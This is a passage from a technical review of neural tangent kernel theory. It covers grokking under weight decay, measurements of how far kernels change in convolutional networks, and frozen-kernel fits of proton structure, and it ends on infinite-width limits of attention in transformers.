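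2. As long as s e^(−λt) is large, a tiny change of direction changes the output a lot. The network can keep fitting its data with the features it had at the start, and it behaves like a kernel method, although its weight norm has fallen enormously.
3. When s e^(−λt) comes down to order 1, at t = ln(s)/λ, small turns no longer suffice and the features have to change.

For any small constant c, the network matches the kernel predictor at time (1 − c) ln(s)/λ. By (1 + c) ln(s)/λ it is close to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for fitting the data with the smallest weight norm. The change therefore takes up a vanishing share of the run, so it looks sudden. In the two-factor model, s = m^(1/4), so ln(s)/λ is the ln(m)/(4λ) found above.

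They tested the theory on a 97 × 97 multiplication table with 5% of the entries visible. For the starting weights in their theorem, the kernel predictor fills every hidden entry with zero. The smallest-norm solution tends to have low rank, so it can recover the table, which has rank 1. With s = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, training fit the visible entries in about 10 steps, and the test loss dropped after about a million steps. The formula gives 230,000 steps, which is reasonably close given that the theorem describes the limit of large s.

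The solution reached late in training can generalize worse than the kernel solution. Lyu and colleagues trained the diagonal linear network that Moroshko and colleagues had studied on a classification problem whose two classes were far apart in Euclidean distance. The kernel solution reached 100% test accuracy, but after much longer training the accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which they call misgrokking.

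The theorems do not cover ReLU networks, and their first-order conditions do not guarantee that a solution has the smallest possible norm. They also give only one time by which the network has left the kernel solution, whereas Boursier and colleagues analyze how the weights move and where they end up.

### The residual that drives the kernel

When s is only moderately large, the network does not wait for ln(s)/λ before its kernel starts to change shape. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, trace the change to the small error that decay leaves after the fit. In a homogeneous network of degree D, where Jθ = Df, decay contributes −Dλf to the rate of change of the outputs. With targets y, the residual r = f − y therefore obeys

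dr/dt = −(K + Dλ) r − Dλ y.

If K is fixed, the residual settles where the right-hand side is zero. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ, the fraction of the target that stays unfitted is

Dλ/(Λ + Dλ).

With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, this is 2% at Λ = 1, 17% at Λ = 0.1 and 67% at Λ = 0.01. The largest errors remain in the directions that the current features represent worst.

The λ in this formula is the decay coefficient divided by the factor multiplying ½‖r‖² in the loss. That factor can be tiny when software averages the squared error over all examples and outputs. In one of Pracher and colleagues' runs it was 1/115,236, so a decay coefficient of 0.000025 corresponds to λ = 2.9.

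The residual feeds back into the kernel. In the two-factor model,

dK/dt = −4rf/m − 2λK.

The second term is the shrinkage that Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari found. With a positive target, the first term is positive as long as weight decay holds the output below the target, and it stops the kernel's shrinkage at 2f/√m. For a network with one hidden layer, Pracher and colleagues derive a similar equation for the kernel's strength along a single direction that matters for the task. The residual strengthens the kernel there, weight decay weakens it, and the kernel's strength decays along directions that carry no part of the target. The derivation assumes that the direction stays roughly an eigenvector, that other directions hardly interfere, and that correcting an error strengthens the kernel in the same direction. Homogeneity does not guarantee the last of these.

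In this reduced system, the kernel's strength along the direction changes on a time scale of 1/λ, so the delay before generalization should be proportional to 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the optimizer's weight decay coefficient. If the decay is too strong, the kernel should never grow enough for the network to generalize.

They tested the prediction on addition modulo 23 by training two large grids of networks:

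| | ReLU network, one hidden layer | Transformer, one block |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates × decay values | 84 × 90 | 42 × 45 |
| Networks trained | 7,560 | 1,890 |
| Steps per network | 24,000 | 60,000 |
| Test accuracy that marks the transition | 10% | 80% |

In both grids, the transition time grew in proportion to 1/(ηλ) among the networks that grokked. The transformers typically crossed the 80% mark after 0.92 decay times, although the derivation does not strictly apply to them because they are not homogeneous. When ηλ was very small, the networks were still memorizing when training ended, and strong decay prevented them from fitting.

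The grids support the scaling much better than they support the details of the mechanism. To match the boundary between memorizing and grokking networks, Pracher and colleagues had to multiply the predicted time by a fitted factor of about 25. They also inferred the kernel strengths from the boundary rather than measuring them, and the fitted strength at the transition is only 0.03% above the strength at the start.

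Direct measurements are better evidence that features change. In a separate network learning addition modulo 97, periodic patterns in the kernel sharpened between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was already high for much of that time. Pracher and colleagues also trained 40 pairs of networks, each pair with identical data and starting weights. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel towards that of a trained network. The networks with the penalty reached 50% test accuracy after 13,500 steps on average, and their partners after 20,200. This shows that an early change to the kernel can shorten the delay, but it does not confirm the one-direction model, because the penalty altered many directions at once.

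### Fixed features keep the same time

Models with fixed features can grok with the same scaling of the delay, so the scaling does not show that features change. Take a linear model with two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), one training input (1, 0) with target 1, and a test input (0, 1) whose true value is 0. Start from w = (0, 5). Training moves w₁ close to 1 within a few units of time. The training loss does not depend on w₂, so only weight decay changes it, and the prediction at the test input is 5e^(−λt). The test error falls to 1% of its initial size at t ≈ 4.6/λ, long after the fit. The kernel is constant throughout, and the linearization at initialization is exact.

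Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that gradient descent on ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, first overfits and then generalizes much later. When the decay coefficient λ is small, the overfitted solution is the one training would reach without decay, and the final solution is the one with the smallest norm. They also warn that when no linear function fits the targets exactly, as with noisy labels, an extremely small λ can prevent generalization altogether.

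Pracher and colleagues accept that a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) could come from either feature learning or slow relaxation with fixed features. To tell which, one has to measure whether the kernel changes shape, not just size.

### Did transformers ever train lazily?

In transformers, the evidence that grokking begins with lazy training is weaker than it first appeared. Kumar and colleagues eliminated grokking in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition by setting α to 0.15, and took this as a sign that laziness controls grokking in transformers too. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) found a problem with using α to control laziness.

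Under squared loss and plain gradient descent, dividing the learning rate by α² offsets the effect of α on step size. The transformer experiments use cross-entropy and AdamW, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so α largely cancels without any correction. Dividing the learning rate by α² anyway makes the steps larger when α is below 1. At α = 0.15, it raises the learning rate 44-fold. Standard versions of AdamW multiply the decay by the learning rate, so the decay per step also rises 44-fold. Both changes are known to speed up grokking.

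When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed, and networks with a larger α generalized sooner. They conclude that in this setting α acts like the temperature of the softmax, which sets how sharply the probabilities respond to the logits. They also tracked the activations just before the output layer on the training data. The effective number of directions these activations occupied changed continuously from the start of training. This is evidence against lazy training in one-layer transformers on one arithmetic task, but it comes from the hidden activations, and they did not measure the tangent kernel.

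Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, reached a similar conclusion for transformers and fully connected networks trained on modular addition, combining permutations and finding the parity of a few hidden input bits. They measured the fewest dimensions to which the last hidden layer can be randomly projected while keeping the classes linearly separable. A smaller number means a better organized representation. Depending on the task and network, between about 20% and 80% of the total improvement on training inputs, and between 5% and 50% on test inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise.

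In this account, the hidden layers improve slowly from the beginning, while the output layer adapts much faster to the training examples. Before grokking, the last layer's kernel was more closely aligned with the labels on training inputs than on test inputs. This gap closed as test accuracy rose, and it was much smaller in comparable networks that did not grok.

They also re-examined a well-known case of grokking on MNIST digits that Kumar and colleagues had used to show the effect of α. This setup multiplies the starting weights by more than four and trains on 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Large starting weights make a network look lazy, but here the hidden representation got worse before test accuracy rose. A new linear classifier trained on that representation lost accuracy in the early epochs. With ordinary starting weights and the full training set, both this decline and the delay in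 test accuracy disappeared.

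## Do networks of ordinary size behave linearly late in training?

The theorems that guarantee linear behaviour from initialization require networks far wider than anyone trains. The argument for a fixed kernel in the last stage of training holds at any width, but that stage can begin too late to matter. Only measurements can show which description, if either, fits a network of ordinary size. Most measurements come from convolutional networks that classify small images. In those networks, the linearization at initialization fails within the first few epochs (passes through the training data). A linearization taken later works much better, but the kernel keeps improving for most of the run.

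### How to test for linearity

Researchers use three main tests:

- Switching to the linearization. They train the network normally up to some epoch, replace it with its linearization at that point, and continue training only the linear model. Switching at epoch 0 tests claim A, and switching later tests claim B. Switching at the very end tests nothing, because the linearization starts with the network's own outputs.
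- Measuring how far the kernel turns. They compute the empirical NTK on the same inputs at two epochs and compare the two matrices.
- Refitting on a frozen kernel. They compute the gradients ∇f at some epoch, discard the network's outputs, and fit a new linear model to the data from zero with those gradients as features. This shows whether the features at that epoch are good enough by themselves.

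The usual measure of turning is the kernel distance,

1 − Tr(K K′) / (‖K‖_F ‖K′‖_F),

where Tr(K K′) adds up the products of matching entries. Doubling a kernel gives a distance of 0, so the measure ignores overall size. If a kernel has eigenvalues 2 and 1 and training swaps them between the two eigenvectors, the distance is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The distance equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the matrices, so small values can hide sizeable turns. A distance of 0.05 is an angle of 18 degrees.

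### Fast at first, then slow

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) ran the switching and turning tests on ResNet20, a residual network with 20 layers. They trained it for 200 epochs on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image sets, with momentum and ordinary learning rates.

The kernel changed direction quickly for two or three epochs, then slowed to a low, roughly constant speed that did not reach zero. A repeat run at a constant learning rate, done to check whether cuts in the learning rate had caused the slowdown, showed the same pattern. A wide residual network and a simple convolutional network behaved similarly.

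The speed here is the kernel distance between checkpoints 0.4 epochs apart, divided by 0.4. This measure cannot distinguish steady change in one direction from back-and-forth jitter caused by random batches. But the kernel also changed slowly between epochs that were far apart, so jitter is not the only cause of the measured speed.

In the switching test, the linearization at initialization did badly. Switching to the linear model after only three or four epochs cut the error by at least a factor of three. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs (15% to 45% of the run) gave about the same error as training the full network for all 200 epochs. The test favours the linear model because the model keeps the outputs that the network had at the switch, and because Fort and colleagues stopped its training where the test error was lowest.

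They also asked why a linear model built at epoch 10, for example, still did worse than the full network. From each switching point, they also continued training the real network at the lowest learning rate that converged within 1,000 epochs. When the switch came in the first few epochs, the real network did better than the linear model even with these small steps. With later switches, the two reached nearly the same error, and both did worse than normal training until the switch came at 30 to 90 epochs. So beyond the first few epochs, the linearization described training with small steps well. The rest of the gap came from large steps, which can move the weights into regions with a different kernel.

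### The same kernel on logarithmic axes

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, used refitting instead. They trained a small convolutional network, the Myrtle CNN with 64 channels in its first layer, to tell dogs from horses in 64,000 synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. They used squared loss and a step size small enough for the initial kernel to train stably. At many points during training they froze the kernel, refitted it to all the training images and recorded its test error.

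For about 140 batches, or half an epoch, the frozen kernel hardly improved, and the network behaved like the linear model at initialization. The kernel's test error then fell approximately as a power law in time until the measurements ended at epoch 32, when the training error dropped below 5%.

A straight line on such a plot is a power law, and a power law looks like a fast phase followed by a slow one on ordinary axes. Suppose that a frozen kernel's test error is 20% at epoch 1 and falls as one over the square root of time:

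| Epochs | Test error | Fall per epoch, in percentage points | Slope on logarithmic axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 20% to 10% | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| 4 to 16 | 10% to 5% | 0.42 | −0.5 |
| 16 to 64 | 5% to 2.5% | 0.05 | −0.5 |

The improvement per epoch slows 64-fold, but each fourfold increase in training time still reduces the error by the same factor. In this example, a kernel frozen halfway through the 64 epochs has 1.4 times the error of the final one, and a kernel frozen at epoch 4 has four times the error. Training time only doubles after the halfway point, so a kernel frozen there can do nearly as well as the final one even if the kernel never stops improving during training. Vyas and colleagues therefore regard their results as compatible with those of Fort and colleagues, but they reject the idea of a transition into a slower phase.

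Both readings are consistent with the argument that the last stage follows a fixed kernel, because that argument applies only when the residual is close to zero, and the logarithmic plot stops well before that point. Vyas and colleagues note that the kernel must eventually stop changing as the training loss goes to zero.

They also measured how quickly the test error falls as the number of training images n grows. It fell roughly as n^(−β), with a different exponent β for each model:

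| Model | β | Fall in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 0.307 | 51% |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 39% |
| Empirical NTK at initialization | 0.185 | 35% |
| Final kernel of a network trained on 64,000 images | 0.097 | 20% |

When they trained the network on n images and refitted its final kernel on the same n images, the kernel was about as accurate as the network. The final kernel therefore accounts for nearly all of the network's advantage over its initial kernel. But the kernel keeps improving with more training data, so a final kernel from a smaller data set does not replace training on a larger one, as the last row shows.

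At practical sizes, widening the networks did not close their gap with the infinite-width kernel. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, both well above the kernel's. With a fixed set of 4,000 images, widening the network first lowered its error and then raised it towards the kernel's. These networks do approach the behaviour described in claim A as they widen, but beyond a certain width they become less accurate.

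### Width against depth

The theorems ask for networks much wider than they are deep, and some of their bounds grow steeply with depth. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested a condition of this kind directly. It guarantees fast convergence for natural gradient descent, an optimizer that multiplies the residual by the inverse of the kernel so that slow directions shrink as fast as the others. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel, the condition requires that

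- λ is positive, and
- the Jacobian J changes by at most √λ/6 anywhere within a distance 3‖r(0)‖/√λ of θ0.

They drew random points at that distance and measured the change in J. If the change exceeds the limit at even one point, the condition fails.

The kernel became invertible at modest widths, around 500 for fully connected networks, but the change in J exceeded its limit in every experiment. On a toy problem with 16 examples, a two-layer ReLU network still exceeded the limit at a width of 10 million. The inputs in that problem lie on a quarter of a circle, so many of them are nearly parallel, which probably makes λ very small. The change in J also shrinks only like m^(−1/6) with width m for this network, so reducing it tenfold takes a million times the width. Networks with three and five layers were even less linear. For a ten-layer wide residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the change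 in J exceeded the limit by many orders of magnitude, and adding images made it worse.

This means the guarantee does not apply to such networks, but it does not show how they train. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and training does not move in random directions. The networks used the NTK scaling, so Wenger and colleagues make no claim about other scalings, such as the maximal-update parametrization.

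Comparing predictions avoids this difficulty but has others. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks of width 10,000 on simulated data with 15 input coordinates. They drew the targets at random from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the NTK of a network with one hidden layer, the best possible conditions for kernel regression. Over 50 trials, the average error was 0.207 for networks with one hidden layer and 0.192 for networks with two, a 7% reduction, while the matching kernels both had errors of about 0.063.

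They conclude that the equivalence between networks and kernels does not hold well in practice, but their experiment cannot show why. Kernel regression gives the result of infinitely long training, whereas they trained the networks for 3,000 or 6,000 epochs at a small learning rate, so the networks may not have fitted the components that are learned slowly. Their regression formula also leaves out the network's random initial function, which affects its predictions at new inputs. Training each network's own linearization for the same number of steps would have separated these effects from nonlinearity.

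St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that the kernel picture allows a network's features to change. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on a text data set. The activations of the last hidden layer moved by an average distance of 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000, although no single unit moved by more than about 0.1. They also prove that the inner product of these activations on two inputs changes during training, even as the width grows.

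Their result corrects a common overstatement, but networks in the kernel regime still do not learn features in the sense used here. The activation vector of a layer of width m has a length of order √m. If it moves by an amount of order 1, its inner products change by a fraction of order 1/√m at most, and the kernel remains nearly constant. The experiment also does not show the limit cleanly, since theory predicts that the largest change in a single unit shrinks with width, but here it rose from 0.096 to 0.138.

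Depth causes a separate problem even at infinite width. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) notes that the limiting kernel loses its dependence on the data as the network deepens, which makes its predictions useless. St-Arnaud and colleagues show that the predictions remain sensible if depth and training time grow at suitable rates with the number of examples. Their theorem is for networks much wider than they are deep, so it does not cover networks whose width and depth are comparable.

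### A frozen kernel in particle physics

The clearest recent success of a frozen kernel comes from a much smaller network. In *The proton structure one mode at a time*, Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2026) studied fits of parton distribution functions, which describe how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. Their network has 763 weights, with two hidden layers of 25 and 20 tanh units and eight outputs, one per function. They trained 120 copies for 20,000 steps of plain gradient descent on squared loss. The data were synthetic versions of 2,968 measurements from experiments that scatter particles off protons, so the true functions were known.

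The network does not interpolate the noisy data. Its loss levels off near 2 per data point, roughly what the noise alone would give. The experiment therefore tests linearity late in training but not at an interpolating solution.

The smaller eigenvalues of the kernel grew quickly for a short time at the start of training. The leading eigenvalues were then nearly constant, and the others rose slowly. Chiefa and colleagues froze the kernel at epoch 15,000 and used it to solve the training equation exactly, starting from fresh random networks instead of the network at epoch 15,000. The solution agreed well with the trained networks at epochs 50, 700 and 20,000 for seven of the eight functions. For the eighth, the average was almost right, but the spread between copies was wrong at small momentum fractions.

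The frozen kernel had about 106 directions with eigenvalues above numerical zero, and the times needed to fit them ranged over 14 orders of magnitude. Only about 30 were fitted within 20,000 epochs, and those were enough to recover the true functions. When Chiefa and colleagues extended the frozen-kernel solution to 10 million epochs, its predictions became much worse, because the slow directions mostly carried noise. The theorems need the greatest widths for these slow directions, but in this problem it was better not to fit them.

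Surprisingly, the kernel at initialization also tracked these networks closely, although their weights moved by about 60% of their starting length. This depended on the size of the starting weights. Chiefa and colleagues repeated the fits with narrower starting distributions:

| Typical starting weight between the hidden layers | Usable kernel directions at the start | Typical epoch at which the loss drops | How long the initial kernel tracks the network |
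|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 (standard) | 77 | falls smoothly from the start | the whole run |
| 0.0094 | 33 | 2,500 | until the drop |
| 0.00042 | 15 | over 10,000 | until the drop |

With small weights, a tanh unit is almost linear in its input, so the network can initially produce only a few simple shapes. The loss plateaus, and the kernel hardly changes. Then the units leave their linear range, many of the kernel's eigenvalues grow by several orders of magnitude, and the loss drops. A kernel that is constant early in training may therefore still change later.

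Freezing the kernel at the end of these runs gave the correct final functions but did not reproduce how the network's functions changed during training. After 500 epochs, the frozen-kernel solution already matched the true functions, while the network was still on its plateau. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025), the predecessor of this study, reported the same mismatch in a simpler fit of a single function.

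### What the final kernel contains

If a final kernel reproduces what a network learned, its leading eigenvectors should correspond to learned features. An eigenvector of the kernel on N inputs assigns one number to each input, so one can compare it with any property of those inputs. Lin made this comparison for Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025).

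Lin collected 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories and labelled the model's predicted next word for each passage according to 14 grammatical properties, such as being a noun or a past-tense verb. For each of the model's 18 layers, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors of a kernel restricted to one weight matrix in that layer. Lin used half the passages to pick the best eigenvector for each property and the other half to score it. The score is the probability that a random passage with the property ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

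The kernel's eigenvectors scored higher than the same number of principal components of the model's activations on 13 of the 14 properties, for example 0.994 against 0.964 for nouns and 0.80 against 0.72 for plurals. The exception was the third person, where the kernel scored 0.84 and the activations 0.86.

This is evidence that the final kernel reflects the structure a network uses, but not that the network is linear. Lin stresses that the models are outside the lazy regime and that the results are correlations, with no test of whether changing these directions changes the model's behaviour. Alignment also does not prove that training created a feature. In a small network that learned modular addition, one group of kernel eigenvectors already matched features of the final algorithm at initialization, because the structure of the inputs produces them.

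### Evidence for claims A, B and C

Claim A fails for convolutional networks of ordinary width with standard training. The initial kernel described the Myrtle CNN for only about half an epoch, and its errors on ResNet20 were several times too large. The proton fits show that a small network can still satisfy A to a good approximation if its starting weights are suitable and a few leading kernel directions can represent the target.

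Claim B has more support, including a test that moves the weights away from those of a trained network. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained ResNet20, trained the copies separately with different random batches, and examined the plane in parameter space through the partly trained network and two trained copies. On this plane they compared the test error of the real network with that of its linearization around either the partly trained network or one of the trained copies. The two errors approximately matched across the region when they made the copies after the first few epochs, but not when they made them earlier.

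The plane spans the distance between separately trained networks, so this radius is large enough to matter in practice. But the agreement is in error rates, and two models can have the same error rate while giving different outputs. The agreement also does not extend to every later stage of normal training, since large steps continued to improve the kernel well after the first few epochs. The measurements support B for small steps from an early checkpoint, but for ordinary steps only from a much later one.

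None of these experiments tests claim C directly. The closest evidence comes from copying a network during training and training the two copies further. If the copies are made after the first two or three epochs, the error does not rise along the straight line between them, but if they are made earlier, a barrier appears. A quadratic bowl would have no barrier, but a flat valley floor or a bowl that rises with the fourth power of distance would also have none. Testing C would require measuring how fast the loss grows as the weights move away from a solution.

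## Does the approximation hold for transformers?

Liu and colleagues' bound on the model Hessian covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, but not attention, the layer that distinguishes a transformer. Researchers have found that some ways of scaling up a transformer lead to a fixed kernel, as in other wide networks, while under others attention keeps changing during training even at infinite size. Fine-tuning a pretrained transformer is a separate question because the linearization is around weights that have already learned features.

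### How an attention layer works

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and keeps a vector for each one. An attention layer lets every token collect information from the others. It consists of one or more heads, each with its own trainable matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. A head works in four steps:

1. It multiplies each token's vector by the three matrices to get a query, a key and a value.
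2. The score of token b for token a is the inner product of a's query and b's key, divided by √N. Here N is the head size, the number of entries in a query.
3. A softmax turns the scores for token a into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 0 and 2, for example, give weights of 0.12 and 0.88.
4. The output for token a is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Another trainable matrix then combines the outputs of the heads, and fully connected layers follow.

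Each attention score is a two-factor model of width N, since it equals (1/√N) Σ q_i k_i for a query q and a key k. It therefore becomes nearly linear in its weights as N grows. But the softmax applied to the scores has curvature that does not shrink with width. Unlike a classifier's final softmax, it cannot be treated as part of the loss, because more layers follow it.

Adding heads reduces the curvature. Suppose each of m heads attends to two tokens with values 1 and 0. Head i outputs g(s_i), where g is the logistic function and s_i is the difference between the two scores. The network adds up these outputs with fixed random signs and a factor 1/√m, and training changes only the s_i, which start as standard normal draws. This is the earlier one-hidden-layer network with heads in place of hidden units. The second derivative of g is at most 0.096 and the square of its first derivative averages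 0.045, so the laziness criterion κ for a residual of 1 is at most about 2.1/√m, which is 0.54 for 16 heads and 0.02 for 10,000.

### One head stays random

*Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) shows that, with the usual division by √N, the output of a single randomly initialized attention head does not become Gaussian, however large the head is, because all the coordinates of the output share the same attention weights, and those weights stay random.

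Consider two tokens with independent random values of typical size 1. If the head gives them weights α and 1 − α, the mean square of its output is α² + (1 − α)². This is 0.5 when the weights are equal and 0.79 when they are 0.88 and 0.12. The mean square therefore depends on the random draw of the scores, and this variation averages out over many heads but not as N increases. Hron and colleagues proved that the output becomes Gaussian as the head size and the number of heads both go to infinity. The tangent kernel also converges to a deterministic limit in this case. With a head size of 1,000, they found a clear departure from a Gaussian for one head and a close match for 100.

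Dividing the scores by N instead of √N also removes the randomness, but it can reduce the layer to a plain average of the tokens. The inner product of two independent random vectors with N entries is typically about √N in size, so dividing it by N leaves about 1/√N, which goes to zero as N grows. Starting with W_Q = W_K avoids this. Even then, Hron and colleagues proved, no choice of starting weights makes the limiting kernel equal to that of a convolutional layer, whereas dividing by √N allows it in principle.

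The softmax has no closed-form kernel under division by √N, so the identity function replaced it in those calculations. The best attention kernel tested, placed on top of a stack of convolutional layers, reached 80.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as an NTK, against 77.4% for a kernel that averages over the whole image. These accuracies are for kernel methods, so they do not show that a trained transformer stays close to its kernel.

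### A guarantee near initialization

Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, proved a guarantee for finite transformers that keep the softmax. Their network has m heads, and each head feeds one hidden unit:

f(X) = (1/√m) Σ c_i σ(U_i · a_i(X))

Here a_i(X) is the output of head i, σ is a smooth bounded activation, and the c_i, the U_i and each head's attention matrix are all trainable. The analysis rests on several assumptions:

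- Each head has a single query, which training does not change, and all token vectors have length at most 1.
- The heads come in pairs that cancel, so the initial output is zero.
- After every step, the algorithm moves the weights of each head back to within a distance of order 1/√m of their starting values.
- The target function belongs to the class that the limiting kernel can represent, with a bound on its size.

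Let n be the number of training examples, d the length of a token vector, and δ and δ′ the allowed probabilities of failure. After τ steps, the mean squared error is at most of order

D²/√τ + √(D log(n/δ)/m) + √(D³/m), where D = d + log(m/δ′).

The first term is the optimization error. The second measures how well m random heads can represent the target, and the third is the error of the linearization at initialization.

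The width that Arda and colleagues require grows only logarithmically with the number of examples, n. For a similar network, a 2023 proof by Wu and colleagues required a width of order n² and token vectors with at least n entries. Arda and colleagues avoid both requirements because they do not need the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to be positive.

The token size matters far more. With the hidden constants set to 1 and δ′ = 0.01, bringing the linearization term down to 0.01 takes about 3 × 10⁸ heads for d = 8, and 5 × 10¹² for d = 768, the size used in the language model BERT. The term with log(n/δ) is negligible at these sizes because it would exceed the linearization term only if log(n/δ) were larger than D², which is about 1,000 even for d = 8.

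For a fixed number of heads, the bound also stops improving once the optimization error is small. Guaranteeing a loss ten times smaller requires about 100 times as many heads. The theorem therefore does not cover training all the way to an interpolating solution. It also imposes laziness through the projection step, whereas the theorems for fully connected networks derive it.

The bound does not depend on sequence length, which is the most useful part of the result. A softmax-weighted average of token vectors with norm at most 1 also has norm at most 1, however many tokens there are. The derivative with respect to the attention matrix contains the weighted covariance of the tokens, whose trace is at most 1 for the same reason. In recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, the corresponding gradient can grow exponentially with sequence length.

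To test the scaling, Arda and colleagues generated 5,000 sequences of 16 tokens, with targets from the kernel's function class, and varied the number of heads from 8 to 256. At the edge of the region the projection allows, the linearization error fell roughly as 1/√m, and so did the lowest training loss. The trend therefore appears at ordinary sizes, although the guarantee does not cover them. In another experiment, they predicted the next value of a series from a value several steps back, without projecting the weights. The transformer's gradients stayed stable as the gap grew, while those of a recurrent network became larger and more erratic.

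### Attention that keeps changing at infinite size

In the toy network of m heads, replacing the factor 1/√m by 1/m divides the Hessian norm by √m and the squared gradient by m. The criterion κ for a residual of 1 then stays at about 2.1 for any number of heads, so an infinitely large transformer need not be lazy. The output multiplier has the same effect in the two-factor model.

In *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024) analysed full transformers trained by stochastic gradient descent with a smaller output multiplier of this kind. They found different limits depending on which part of the network grows.

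As the head size N grows, the attention scores have to be inner products divided by N, because with other scalings the gradients diverge after two or more steps. In this limit, every head in a layer follows the same equations, so the layer computes the same thing as a single head. In vision transformers trained for 2,500 steps, the variance of the attention scores between heads fell like 1/N² under this scaling but did not fall when the inner products were divided by √N.

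If the number of heads grows instead and the head size stays fixed, the heads remain different, and each follows its own random path through training. Averages over all the heads become deterministic. Hron and colleagues had found these differences between heads at initialization, and Bordelon and colleagues showed that they persist while the network learns features. With enough heads, two random initializations therefore produce the same kernel at every training step, but this deterministic kernel can still change greatly between the first step and the last.

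| What grows | Scores divided by | Output multiplier | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head size, one head | √N | kernel scaling | attention weights stay random |
| Head size | N | kernel scaling | every token gets equal weight, unless W_Q = W_K at the start |
| Head size and number of heads | √N | kernel scaling | fixed, deterministic kernel |
| Head size | N | feature-learning scaling | attention changes, and all heads become identical |
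| Number of heads | √N or N | feature-learning scaling | attention changes, and the heads differ |

Transformers add the output of each block to its input, and a deep one has to shrink these additions to stay stable. With L layers, multiplying each addition by 1/√L freezes the weights inside each attention block as L goes to infinity, although the vectors passing through the network still change. Parts of a transformer can therefore be lazy while the network as a whole learns features. With a factor of 1/L, the attention weights learn too, but the initial kernel carries less information about the inputs.

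Bordelon and colleagues hold the number of training steps fixed as the model grows, so their limits do not describe a late phase that lengthens with model size. Their measurements suggest that this matters, because in small vision transformers the squared difference from the many-head limit fell in inverse proportion to the number of heads early in training, but fell more slowly as heads were added after further training.

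Some tasks require the attention pattern to change during training. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained a single attention head to copy the previous token, which requires putting all the attention weight on one position. With little data, softmax attention stayed evenly spread. At about 300 training sequences the loss dropped abruptly, and with more data the attention sharpened into the copying pattern. Without the softmax, the pattern formed gradually. Their theory predicts the most probable attention pattern given the data, and networks trained with Adam showed the same transition. A linearization at initialization cannot describe this abrupt change, because it keeps the features of the evenly spread attention.

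Transformers of ordinary size seem to change substantially early in training, judging by the earlier measurements on a vision transformer and on small transformers that grok.

### The claim that no practical width is enough

Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) claim in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* that even simplified attention would need more than 10²⁴ hidden units to behave like its kernel on MNIST, and more than 10²⁹ on CIFAR-10. They replace the exponential in the softmax with its first-order expansion, and the query, key and value matrices with the identity. For a training set X with one example per row, the attention output is XXᵀX, and a two-layer ReLU network then processes each row of this output.

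The argument runs through the matrix G = XXᵀ, which holds the inner products of the training examples. The inner products of the transformed examples are

(XXᵀX)(XXᵀX)ᵀ = G³.

Cubing a matrix cubes its eigenvalues and therefore its condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest positive one. For MNIST, the condition number rises from about 1,200 to 1.7 billion. Minoza and colleagues derive a width of order c⁶ n log n, where c is the condition number of G and n is the number of examples. With c = 1,200 and n = 60,000, this is about 2 × 10²⁴.

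The algebra is correct, but the proof shows only that this width is sufficient, not that it is necessary. It gives an upper bound on the distance between the kernel of a random finite network and the infinite-width kernel, then finds the width at which that bound becomes small. The true distance can be far below the bound, so a narrower network may also be wide enough. Proving that a narrower network fails would require a lower bound on the distance, which the proof does not give.

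The comparison with the smallest eigenvalue has a further problem. MNIST has 60,000 examples with 784 pixels each, so G³ has at least 59,216 zero eigenvalues. The inequality used in the proof then gives only a lower bound of zero on the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel. The proof uses the smallest positive eigenvalue instead, without justifying the substitution.

The same formula fails for the network that Minoza and colleagues use as a control, a ReLU network without attention. For this network they give a width of order c² n log n, or about 10¹² on MNIST, yet they describe it as converging to its kernel at widths up to 4,096. They measured the distance between each trained network's predictions and those of its infinite-width kernel:

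| Data | Network | Width 16 | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | without attention | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST | with attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | without attention | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | with attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

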